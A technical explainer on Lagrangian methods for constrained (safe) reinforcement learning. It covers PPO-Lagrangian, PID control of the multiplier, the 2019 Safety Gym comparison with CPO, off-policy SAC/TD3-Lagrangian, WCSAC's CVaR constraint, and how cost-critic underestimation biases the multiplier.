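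Early stopping matters more in PPO-Lagrangian than in ordinary PPO because a change in λ changes the score of every action. It can help keep the actor from overreacting to one noisy cost estimate, but the actor may then need several epochs to respond to a justified increase in λ.

Readers can infer little about these settings from the name "PPO-Lagrangian", and sometimes not even how λ is updated. For example, the PPO-Lagrangian agent in FSRL, another library, uses the PID multiplier described below. Two papers can therefore report different scores for "PPO-Lagrangian" without either being wrong.

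### Measured cost as the signal for λ

As in RCPO, the λ update uses the measured average cost of whole episodes, so errors in the cost critic do not affect it directly. The average is undiscounted, so the algorithm can compare it with a limit of 25 per episode without conversion.

The cost critic still affects the actor, but λ can correct some of its errors. If the critic estimates every cost advantage at half its true size, the actor gives too little weight to cost, measured cost stays above the limit, and λ rises. Once λ is about twice what it would otherwise have been, the balance between reward and cost is right again. This works only for errors that affect all actions alike. If the critic's estimates leave out one kind of hazard, a higher λ makes the actor avoid the other hazards more strongly but may do little about that one.

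Off-policy algorithms that update λ from the cost critic can lose this correction, because λ may fall while the true cost is still above the limit if the critic's estimate is too low. The documentation of one off-policy codebase, reposted on Ecosyste.ms, recommends keeping episode length fixed because the estimate of episode cost can otherwise become unstable. PPO-Lagrangian avoids converting the critic's estimate into an episode cost.

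The measured average cost is noisy, however. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30, the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of about 6.7, so a policy whose true average cost is 25 will often have a measured average as low as 18 or as high as 32. Halving the error requires four times as many episodes.

The average can also be out of date because it describes the policy that collected the data, before the current update. OmniSafe's logger averages over a window of episodes, and if that window is longer than an epoch, the average also includes episodes from older policies. For example, a window of 100 episodes would span five epochs of 20 episodes each.

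The larger drawback of on-policy learning is the number of environment steps it needs. Ray and colleagues trained their two simple robots for 10 million steps, which allows only about 333 updates of λ at 30,000 steps per epoch. They trained their four-legged robot for 100 million steps. Even if a 10-million-step run stayed exactly at the limit d = 25 throughout, it would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

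### PID control of λ

Stooke and colleagues replace the plain update with a PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering. The controller sets λ = max(0, K_P(Ĵ_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D), where Ĵ_C is the cost in the current epoch, I is the running sum of past violations, kept at or above zero, and D is the increase in cost since the last epoch, or zero if cost fell. The K_P term reacts to the current violation, the K_I term reproduces the plain update, and the K_D term raises λ as soon as cost starts to climb, even before it reaches the limit.

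In the earlier example with costs of 60, 45 and 20, the plain update set λ to 0.35, 0.55 and 0.50. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.02 gives 1.05, 0.95 and 0.40, so λ is higher than under the plain update while the policy violates the limit and lower once it complies.

Stooke and colleagues tested faster plain updates on DoggoGoal2, in which a four-legged robot walks to goals among many hazards, with a cost limit of 50. Raising λ's learning rate shrank the oscillations in cost and eventually removed them, but the robot also earned less reward. On a button-pressing task, a fast plain update made the cost weight u swing between its extremes from one epoch to the next, so the actor kept switching between maximizing reward and avoiding cost. With the K_P term and a moderate K_I, λ held fairly steady, and reward stayed high over a wide range of learning rates. The K_D term removed the initial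 overshoot in cost on the same button task.

OmniSafe's benchmark is less favorable to PID control. On all eight of its navigation tasks, each with d = 25, PPO with PID control had a smaller reported spread in cost than PPO-Lagrangian but also a lower reward. Its mean cost was lower on four tasks and higher on the other four. In PointGoal1, for example, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 12.96 at a cost of 25.80 ± 34.99, and the PID version earned 8.43 at a cost of 25.74 ± 7.83. With TRPO, PID control reduced reward on six of the eight tasks.

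These results don't directly contradict those of Stooke and colleagues, who chose the controller settings by hand and trained a different network, with a memory component, for up to 40 million steps on some tasks. It seems likely that PID control makes cost steadier with reasonable settings, while any gain in reward depends on tuning, which also affects how Lagrangian baselines rank against other methods.

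### Language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) applies PPO-Lagrangian to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model is the policy, and each answer it writes is an episode. One learned model scores the answer's helpfulness as the reward, and another scores its harmfulness as the cost. A training script for this kind of PPO-Lagrangian on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, uses separate critics for reward and cost and a cost limit of 0. Its λ starts at 1, has a learning rate of 0.1 and cannot exceed 5. With the usual division by 1 + λ, reward and cost start with equal weight, and reward always keeps at least a sixth of the total. The main difference from robot simulation is that the costs are estimated by a model instead of measured directly. If the cost model fails to detect some kind of harmful answer, the average cost appears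 low and λ falls. The language-model version therefore loses much of the protection that measured costs give on-policy methods. The limit also applies to the average score, so a few very harmful answers can pass if enough others score well below zero.

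## The 2019 Safety Gym comparison

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian became standard baselines through the 2019 study in which Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym. Until then, researchers mostly tested safe exploration methods on different tasks with different measures. Some compared cost curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often a robot entered a forbidden state during training. Ray and colleagues wanted shared tasks and a shared scoring method, and they ran five algorithms on the tasks to give later work a starting point.

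### Robots, tasks and costs

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forward or backward. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it has to learn to walk.

Each robot can face three tasks. In Goal, it travels to a target area, and a new target appears each time it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it pushes a box to a target area. The robot earns reward for getting closer as well as for finishing, so it gets useful feedback before it first succeeds.

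The robot can incur a cost from several kinds of object. Hazards are circles on the floor that it should stay out of, vases are fragile objects it should not touch, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects it has to avoid. In the Button tasks, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. Levels 1 and 2 together contain 18 tasks with a cost. Researchers can use the nine tasks at level 0 to check whether an algorithm can learn the task without one.

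The experiments combine all unsafe events into one binary cost. A step on which the robot stands in a hazard and also hits a vase costs 1, the same as a step on which it only brushes the vase. The cost limit therefore restricts how many steps the robot spends doing something unsafe, regardless of how bad each step is.

Safety Gym rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so a robot has to react to what its simulated sensors detect rather than memorize one safe path.

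### Protocol and measures

Ray and colleagues compared PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost, with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. They set the cost limit at d = 25 and trained for 10 million steps on Point and Car and 100 million on Doggo, with three random seeds (independent training runs) per task. They tuned the settings of each class of algorithm by hand. Training one algorithm on all 18 tasks with a single seed takes 720 million steps, so they recommend a subset of six tasks for researchers with less computing power.

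They report three measures:

- **Return** is the average total reward per episode at the end of training.
- **Violation** is the amount by which the average cost per episode at the end of training exceeds d, or zero if it does not.
- **Cost rate** is the average cost per step over the whole training run.

Rewards and costs differ a lot between tasks, so they divide each measure by the value that unconstrained PPO reached on the same task. For violation, the formula is:

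normalized violation = max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C of PPO − d)

Suppose PPO ends with a return of 20 and a cost of 125, and a constrained algorithm ends with a return of 8 and a cost of 30. The constrained algorithm's normalized return is 8/20 = 0.4, and its normalized violation is 5/100 = 0.05.

Ray and colleagues include the cost rate among their three metrics because a policy can be safe at the end of training after a very unsafe learning process. They prefer it to counting violations above the limit because even unsafe events within the limit carry some risk. It also allows comparison between runs of different lengths, although a long run can dilute early mistakes. They concede that a run whose cost swings wildly is clearly worse than a steady one but can have the same cost rate. Many later benchmarks omit the cost rate and compare only the final return and cost, according to *Revisiting Safe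 Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024).

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it, regardless of return. Between two agents that meet the limit, one dominates if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. If each is better on one measure, neither dominates.

The rule follows directly from treating safety as a constraint, but it can be harsh. With a cost limit of 25, a robot that stands still and earns no reward ranks above one that does the task well at a cost of 26. Ray and colleagues apply the rule a little loosely to averages, accepting a violation that is zero within noise.

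### Results

The table gives the averages over all 18 tasks and over the six Doggo tasks. Each number is relative to unconstrained PPO.

| Tasks | Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All 18 | TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| All 18 | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| All 18 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| All 18 | CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
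| Doggo | PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Doggo | TRPO | 0.688 | 1.513 | 1.029 |
| Doggo | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
| Doggo | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.277 |
| Doggo | CPO | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.878 |

On a task where PPO's final cost is 125, PPO-Lagrangian's average violation of 0.026 would correspond to a cost of 27.6, and CPO's 0.593 to a cost of 84.3. The Lagrangian methods therefore came close to the limit of 25, and CPO did not. The Lagrangian methods' small violations may overstate how far they exceeded the limit, since the formula counts runs that end above it without offsetting them with runs that end below it, so an algorithm whose cost fluctuates around 25 will always have a positive average violation.

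CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but it comes last of the three under the ranking rule. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other over all 18 tasks, because TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has a lower cost rate. On the Point tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, with a return of 0.565 against 0.348 and a cost rate of 0.274 against 0.278.

Raising the difficulty from level 1 to level 2 cut PPO-Lagrangian's return from 0.354 to 0.126 and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 0.509 to 0.153.

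Results were even worse with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO and TRPO both learned to walk and earned high returns, so the robot was not too hard to control. The Lagrangian methods stayed near the cost limit but earned almost no return. Ray and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion, but they don't identify the cause. One plausible reason is that a robot that can't yet walk well can easily reduce its cost by stopping, and once λ is high, it has little incentive to practice walking. When Stooke and colleagues later used Doggo to compare multiplier updates, they set looser limits, such as 200 on DoggoButton1, so their results don't show whether the robot can do well at a limit of 25.

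The choice of tasks also changes the averages considerably. Without the Doggo tasks, the average returns of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian rise to about 0.36 and 0.47. The recommended six-task subset has four Point tasks, one Car task and one Doggo task, and only one of the six is at level 2. TRPO-Lagrangian's return is 0.565 on this subset and 0.331 on the full set, so a paper that reports only the subset can make the same algorithm look much stronger.

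### Why CPO's failure was a surprise

CPO was supposed to be the safer method. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented it as the first general policy search algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning with a guarantee of nearly meeting the constraint at every update. Like TRPO, it looks for the best policy close to the current one, but it adds a condition on cost:

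J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The first term is the cost of the current policy π_k. The second estimates how much the update will change that cost, based on the cost advantages of the new policy's actions. If the current cost is 22 and d is 25, the estimated increase can be at most 3. If the current cost is 40, the update has to reduce the estimated cost by at least 15. When no step of the allowed size can do that, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

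Because CPO computes a new weight on cost at each update, it avoids the lag of a gradually adjusted λ.

The case for CPO rested mainly on experiments, because its theoretical guarantee is weak at typical settings. If the new policy is within the allowed distance δ of the previous one, its cost can exceed the limit d by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With typical values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 1,400ε. An ε of 0.05 would allow an overshoot of 70, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 when the cost at each step is 0 or 1.

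Those experiments favored CPO. Achiam, Held and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to gather apples while avoiding bombs. They compared CPO with a Lagrangian baseline that used the same kind of trust-region update and so was very similar to TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO kept cost close to the limit on all five robot and task combinations. The baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or undershot it earlier. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the Point robot within the limit but could substantially reduce its return.

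Ray and colleagues found that CPO failed to meet the limit on virtually every Safety Gym task, while the Lagrangian methods met it more or less reliably. They call the result surprising and say it contradicts the 2017 paper. In its announcement, OpenAI described the results as preliminary but also as "overturning a previous result in the field". Joshua Achiam was the first author of the CPO paper and a co-author of the Safety Gym study, so deliberate neglect of CPO is unlikely to explain its poor results.

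In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) infers that CPO's estimate of the cost was wrong, because CPO did keep that estimate within the limit. The estimate considers the new policy's actions only in states that the old policy visited. If a small change in steering takes the robot toward a different group of obstacles, the old data may include little about them. This problem is probably worse in a crowded Safety Gym layout than in the 2017 tasks, and errors in the cost critic add to it.

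The Lagrangian methods also rely on approximate cost advantages, but a rising λ can correct some of the errors. CPO also responds to measured cost, but it doesn't account for earlier failures, so if it overestimates how much each update will reduce cost, it can repeat the mistake every time. The 2017 paper presented recalculating the weight from scratch at each update as an advantage, but on harder tasks it may have been a weakness. Achiam describes the PID multiplier as an attempt to combine CPO's fast response with the reliability of the Lagrangian methods.

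Ray and colleagues also left out cost shaping, which gave the 2017 version of CPO a safety margin. That version trained a model to predict whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, added the predicted probability to the cost, and applied the limit to this larger total. Leaving it out cannot easily explain the whole failure, because Achiam and colleagues found that CPO nearly met the limit without it. But they tested this on easier tasks, and the margin might have helped more on Safety Gym.

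### How far the results go

The study's best-supported result is the more than twentyfold difference in violation between CPO and the Lagrangian methods. Each average covers 54 training runs, but the result applies only to one limit, d = 25, and one implementation of CPO.

The low returns of the Lagrangian methods are harder to interpret. They gave up two-thirds to three-quarters of PPO's return, but PPO earned that return by breaking the limit, so a feasible policy may be unable to match it. The study does not measure the best return possible within the limit, so we can't tell how much of the loss was unavoidable under the limit and how much was due to the algorithms. Stooke and colleagues later reported a new state of the art on Safety Gym with their PID multiplier, which suggests that at least some of the loss was avoidable.

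Ray and colleagues also warn that their hand-tuning does not show the best performance each class of algorithm can reach. This matters most for the comparison between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, since the gap is modest and the averages have no measure of spread. It also matters for later papers, which disagree about how strong these baselines are. A Lagrangian method that reuses the 2019 settings on a new task has not been tuned for that task.

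Achiam considers Safety Gym useful for checking whether a learning procedure is well designed, but not for judging whether a system is safe to deploy, because its hazards are only crude versions of those in real robotics. Researchers have built on it extensively, including in successors such as Safety-Gymnasium and *GUARD* (2023).

*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which introduces a toolkit for autonomous driving, also criticizes the 2019 code because its on-policy algorithms need many environment steps. Ray and colleagues themselves called methods with a memory of past experience a particularly interesting direction.

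## Off-policy Lagrangian algorithms built on SAC, TD3 and DDPG

Off-policy Lagrangian algorithms reuse stored data, so they need far fewer new environment steps than the 10 million or more per task used in the 2019 Safety Gym comparison. *SGPC* trains SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian for 1 million steps on four of its tasks and 3 million on the other four.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, trace SAC-Lagrangian to a 2020 paper by Ha and colleagues, whose method limited the cost at every time step. They generalize the method to limit an episode's total cost, and note that OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents code takes a similar approach. Reusing data makes it harder to estimate the current policy's cost, and λ depends on that estimate.

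### The four updates

At each environment step the program stores the state s, action a, reward r, cost c and next state s′ in the replay buffer. It then draws a random batch of stored steps, 256 in *SGPC*, and makes four updates:

1. The reward critic moves its estimate Q_R(s, a) toward r + γQ_R(s′, a′).
2. The cost critic moves its estimate Q_C(s, a) toward c + γQ_C(s′, a′).
3. The actor changes its parameters to reduce −Q_R(s, π(s)) + λQ_C(s, π(s)).
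4. The multiplier changes to reduce λ(d − Q_C(s, π(s))).

The current actor chooses the action a′ in s′, regardless of what the robot originally did there, so the critics can learn about the current policy from old data. The estimates on the right-hand side come from target networks, which are copies of the critics that change slowly to keep the targets fairly stable.

In the actor update, PPO makes actions that the robot tried more or less likely, whereas these algorithms calculate how the two critics' estimates change with the action and shift the actor accordingly. If driving slightly faster raises Q_R by 0.3 and Q_C by 0.2, the update shifts the actor toward driving faster when λ is below 1.5 and slower when it is above. The actor update uses only these slopes, so it stays the same if the cost critic is too low by the same amount everywhere. That error does affect λ, because the fourth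 update uses the level of the estimate.

The fourth update is equivalent to the usual multiplier update. The derivative of λ(d − Q_C) with respect to λ is d − Q_C, so a gradient descent step gives λ ← max(0, λ + η(Q_C − d)).

Off-policy algorithms differ in how fast λ learns, whereas RCPO's proof requires λ to learn slowest. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) usually gives λ a higher learning rate than any of the networks, because a slow λ does not make the actor safe quickly enough. On its locomotion tasks, *SGPC* uses a lower learning rate for λ (0.00001) than for the actor (0.0003).

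### What changes between SAC, TD3 and DDPG

| | SAC-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian | DDPG-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's output | a distribution over actions | one action | one action |
| Exploration | samples from the distribution | adds noise to the action | adds noise to the action |
| Reward critics | two | two | one |
| Reward estimate in the actor loss | the smaller of the two | always the same one of the two | the only one |
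| Next action a′ in the critic targets | sampled from the actor | the actor's action plus a little noise | the actor's action |

The noise in TD3's targets is called target smoothing. It stops the actor from exploiting a narrow, mistaken peak in the critic's estimates.

SAC also adds its entropy term, so the actor loss becomes β log π(a|s) − Q_R(s, a) + λQ_C(s, a), where β is the entropy weight. SAC-Lagrangian therefore adjusts both β and λ, which can conflict because random actions near a hazard cause cost. Yang and colleagues recommend setting a low minimum entropy, or none, in safety-critical tasks.

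The best feasible policy in a CMDP may need to be random, as in the earlier example where the robot should take the short route half the time. The deterministic actors in TD3 and DDPG can take only one of the two routes from a given starting point. SAC's actor can randomize, but it usually samples from a bell curve around one action, which suits small variations better than a choice between two separate routes. In practice the starting point usually varies, so a deterministic actor can still take different routes in different episodes.

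Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates is cautious for reward but not for cost, which it tends to underestimate. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) train two critics per constraint and use the smaller estimate. The SAC-Lagrangian version that *SGPC* builds on has a single cost critic.

### Which cost estimate should move λ

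The updates above adjust λ using the cost critic's estimates, averaged over states from the replay buffer. These estimates are available at every training step and don't depend on a few noisy episodes. The alternative is to use the measured cost of recent steps or episodes, as PPO-Lagrangian does.

Besides carrying the critic's own errors, the critic signal averages over the wrong states. The constraint limits the expected cost from the start of an episode, but the buffer contains states from every point in an episode and from old policies. On four of *SGPC*'s five locomotion tasks, the buffer holds 1 million steps and training lasts 1 million steps, so nothing leaves it. The last batches can still include states from the first episodes, and λ responds partly to what the current policy would do in states it may no longer visit.

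Yang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this and argue that the replacement is valid when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because each visited state can then count as a starting state. They expect the mismatch with old policies to shrink over time, and report that the method also works well when these conditions do not hold.

### Fresh data, noise and reuse

Roy and colleagues used the measured signal. They trained video game characters at Ubisoft, where designers want to state rules such as "stand in lava at most 1% of the time". Each cost is 1 when the character breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and each limit is the share of steps on which it may break that rule. When they first tried fixed penalty weights, only two of 49 combinations gave a good feasible policy with two rules, and none of 343 did with three.

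Measuring the current policy's constraint violations works poorly with SAC, which normally updates the actor after every environment step. Each measurement would rest on a single step, and for a rule the character breaks 1% of the time, it would be zero 99 times out of 100. Keeping the policy fixed while collecting a large batch gives a good estimate but loses most of SAC's efficiency. Roy and colleagues also tried updating λ very often from large sets of older steps, but the multipliers overshot badly and had trouble settling.

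In the smaller of two game environments, they compromise by updating the networks every 200 steps and λ every 2,000 steps, using the latest 2,000 steps. Each estimate therefore mixes data from about ten versions of the policy. However, updating the networks this rarely means they reuse data far less. With a batch of 256 for every 200 new steps, each stored step enters only about 1.3 batches on average, compared with 256 if the networks trained after every step. PPO reuses its data more than this, since it makes several passes over it.

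In the larger environment, λ changes at every step, based on the latest 5,000 steps. This resembles the frequent updates that had caused overshoot, but the learning rate for λ is 600 times lower. The agent met four constraints and completed its task, though it needed up to 50 million steps.

With K constraints, Roy and colleagues train K + 1 kinds of critic, one for the reward and one for each cost. As with PPO-Lagrangian's two critics, changing λ does not change any critic's target. Separate critics alone did not keep training stable. In one test, they trained the agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, before replacing it with a feasible one. The multiplier kept growing, the critics' errors exploded, and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they scaled the weights on the reward and costs to sum to 1, which serves the same purpose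 as dividing by 1 + λ.

Under five constraints at once, the agent satisfied all of them but did not learn to reach its goal, much like Doggo in Safety Gym. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The agent learned even faster when the multiplier on that constraint could also raise the weight on the ordinary reward. TD3-Lagrangian with the same additions also met all the constraints and performed well.

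### A discounted critic and an undiscounted limit

Because Roy and colleagues measure a share of steps, they can compare it directly with the limit. The critic's estimate is discounted, so the limit needs a conversion first. If cost is evenly spread over T steps, the equivalent discounted limit is:

d′ = (d / T) × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

The limit d′ depends strongly on γ. For d = 25 and T = 1,000, it is 0.25 at γ = 0.9, 2.5 at γ = 0.99 (as in the earlier example), and 15.8 at γ = 0.999.

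An algorithm that compares the cost critic with 25 instead of 2.5 raises λ only when the policy's cost return exceeds about 250, meaning the robot is unsafe a quarter of the time. If a policy that ignores safety has a cost return of 60, its discounted cost is about 6, so λ stays at zero and SAC-Lagrangian trains exactly like SAC. The mistake is easy to miss because λ also stays at zero when a constraint is easy to meet.

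Yang and colleagues convert their limit of 15 per episode, which becomes 1.5 under the formula above, for both SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC. The conversion also makes λ change more slowly. A policy that exceeds the limit by 10 per episode exceeds it by only 1 in discounted units, so λ rises a tenth as fast at the same learning rate.

The conversion is only approximate when costs are spread unevenly, as they usually are. The table shows the discounted cost of an episode with 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000, at γ = 0.99.

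| When the unsafe steps occur | Discounted cost from the first state | Average over all states of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| The first 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Evenly spread | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 25 steps in a row, halfway through | 0.15 | 2.5 |

The discounted cost of the same 25 unsafe steps, measured from the first state, can be anywhere from less than 0.15 to 22.2, depending on when they occur. Averaged over all states in the episode, it is close to 2.5 unless the cost comes near the start. Averaging over replayed states therefore makes the converted limit more accurate, as long as those states resemble the ones the current policy visits.

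### What the libraries do

Published formulas do not reliably show what the code does. *SGPC* compares a critic with γ = 0.99 directly with d = 25 and mentions no conversion. But its SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian baselines, which come from OmniSafe with default settings, stayed close to the undiscounted limit on PointGoal1. Their costs were 21.3 and 24.1 at a limit of 25, 11.7 and 15.8 at a limit of 15, and 5.1 and 4.1 at a limit of 5. Without a conversion, those limits would have allowed costs of about 250, 150 and 50. OmniSafe's code therefore very likely either converts the limit or updates λ using measured episode costs.

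In *OmniSafe*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) credit the library's Lagrangian versions of SAC, TD3 and DDPG to Ray and colleagues. They note that OpenAI has not maintained its Safety Starter Agents code since releasing it. Code that estimates episode cost from the critic needs a fixed episode length T, because the conversion depends on T.

### WCSAC and the worst episodes

Even with an accurate signal for updating λ, the constraint limits only the average cost. Yang and colleagues give the example of a two-step episode with a cost limit of 1.95. At each step the agent can move, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, which gives neither. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 has an expected cost of 1.8, which satisfies the constraint, but it moves twice and exceeds the limit in 81% of episodes.

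Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) replaces the average cost in the constraint with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes must have a mean cost no higher than the cost limit d. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and WCSAC is the same as SAC-Lagrangian.

To estimate CVaR, WCSAC learns the variance of the future cost as well as its mean, with a separate network for each. It assumes that the future cost follows a bell curve, an idea it takes from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which gives a simple formula:

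Γ = Q_C + φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α × √V_C

Here V_C is the estimated variance, φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The factor in front of the square root is about 0.2 for α = 0.9, 0.8 for α = 0.5 and 1.75 for α = 0.1. Γ replaces Q_C in the actor and multiplier losses.

Suppose the discounted limit is 1.5, the critic's mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.5. Γ is 1.1 for α = 0.9, 1.4 for α = 0.5 and 1.88 for α = 0.1. With the same policy and critic, λ falls at α = 0.9 and α = 0.5 but rises at α = 0.1.

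Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on a simplified Safety Gym task in which the Point robot drives to a fixed goal past a fixed hazard, with d = 15. They trained three policies per algorithm for 3 million steps and ran each policy for 100 test episodes.

| Algorithm | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
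| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit on average, but its worst episodes were much worse than those of SAC, which ignores cost. The worst tenth of episodes accounted for 14.2 of its mean cost of 14.3, so the other 90% had almost no cost. Only WCSAC with α = 0.1 kept the worst tenth under 15, and it earned the lowest return of the six.

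SAC-Lagrangian's result is close to the worst that its mean cost allows. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives bounds that show why. If the learned mean cost is at most b and the critic's typical error is δ, the worst fraction α of episodes can still have an average cost of up to (b + δ)/α, because all the cost may fall in those episodes. If the learned CVaR is at most b, the bound is b + δ/√α. With b = 2.5, δ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the bound is 30 when the mean is constrained and about 4.1 when CVaR is constrained.

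The table is less convincing as a comparison of algorithms. The worst tenth is 30 episodes, which could all come from one bad SAC-Lagrangian policy out of three. WCSAC with α = 0.9 constrains nearly the same quantity as SAC-Lagrangian, yet it had less than a third of the mean cost and twice the return. Chance differences between training runs seem more likely to explain this gap than the small added term in Γ. WCSAC with α = 0.9 also used less than a third of its cost allowance.

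Another weakness of the original WCSAC is its assumption that total cost follows a bell curve. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested it on a toy game in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission, and riskier missions bring more reward and more cost. In one variant of the game, spies who gather too little information retire after five missions, so the distribution of total cost has two peaks. There, the original WCSAC broke the cost limit at low values of α, where it should have been most cautious. A second version of WCSAC learns the quantiles of the cost distribution, such as the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below, and averages the highest ones. It met the limit at every α but was more conservative than necessary at low values.

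Other groups' tests of WCSAC have had mixed results. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compares WCSAC at α = 0.9 with its own SAC variant and reports that its variant had similar costs but higher returns in most environments. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reimplements the Gaussian version with α = 0.1 and d = 25 on four locomotion tasks. The worst tenth of episodes stayed within the limit in every training run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not in every run on Hopper or Walker2d. That implementation fixes λ at 5, so it tests WCSAC's critic without the adaptive multiplier.

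## Errors in the cost critic and what they do to the multiplier

Off-policy Lagrangian algorithms often update λ from the cost critic, so an error in that critic changes both the weight on cost and the actor's choice of actions. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason most Lagrangian methods have stayed on-policy. They and others find that the critic's errors are mostly underestimates of the policy's cost.

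### Ranking and level

A reward critic can be badly wrong and still train a good actor. If two actions are worth 100 and 90 and the critic estimates 60 and 50, the actor still learns to prefer the first because the order is right.

The cost critic's estimates also have to be accurate in absolute terms, because the multiplier update compares them with a fixed limit. Suppose a policy's true cost is 30, the limit is d = 25 and the critic estimates 22. With a step size of 0.01, λ should rise by 0.01 × (30 − 25) = 0.05. Instead it falls by 0.03, which weakens the penalty even though the policy is exceeding the limit.

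A single wrong update to the multiplier λ does little harm, but a persistent error in the cost critic adds up over thousands of updates. λ stops moving only when the critic's estimate equals the cost limit d. If d is 25 and the estimate is always 8 too low, λ stops moving at a true cost of 33, so the error has the same effect as raising the limit to 33. This error doesn't show up in a training log that records only the critic's estimate, because the estimate settles at 25 as intended.

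A small error in the critic's output can correspond to a much larger error in cost per episode. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 per episode becomes 2.5, so an error of 8 per episode is only 0.8 in the critic's output.

### Why the estimates come out low

Noise alone can bias the critic's cost estimate for the chosen action downward. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 20, and the critic independently estimates each at 18 or 22 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the smaller of the two is 22 only when both are 22, which happens a quarter of the time. Its expected value is therefore 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 22 = 19. If the actor always picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is too low by 1 on average. With five such actions, the expected minimum is about 18.1.

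In general, if the errors average zero for every action, then:

E[min over a of Q̂_C(s, a)] ≤ min over a of Q_C(s, a)

Here Q̂_C is the estimated cost and Q_C is the true cost. The same effect makes reward critics overestimate, because the actor is trained to maximize their estimates. TD3 uses a second reward critic to correct for this.

The actor in SAC-Lagrangian takes gradient steps toward a higher Q_R − λQ_C rather than an exact minimum, so λ determines how strongly it favors actions with underestimated costs. At λ = 0 it ignores the cost critic, and in the example the estimate for the action it chooses would average 20. The bias is therefore likely to be largest when λ is large, usually after the policy has been over the limit for a while. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, also expect underestimation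 mainly during violations.

Gao and colleagues adapt a proof from the TD3 paper to gradient steps. It shows that after a small enough step toward lower estimated cost, the estimate for the new policy is no higher than that policy's true cost. But the proof assumes that the critic does not overestimate the cost of the policy that a perfect critic would have produced. It better explains why a low estimate persists than how it arises.

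### How the bias spreads

The cost critic bootstraps, so its target c + γQ̂_C(s′, a′) contains its own estimate for the next state. If that estimate is too low, so is the target, and the error passes to the estimate for the preceding state.

Suppose the actor's preference for low estimates lowers the next state's estimate by δ everywhere, on top of whatever error B the critic already has. The error then settles where B = γ(B − δ), which gives:

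B = −γδ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 this is −99δ. A bias of 0.01 per step accumulates to about −1, which corresponds to roughly 10 unsafe steps per episode, and λ would settle when the policy's cost is about 35 instead of 25. This is close to a worst case because it assumes equally large new errors in every state. New data should correct the estimates in states that the current policy visits often.

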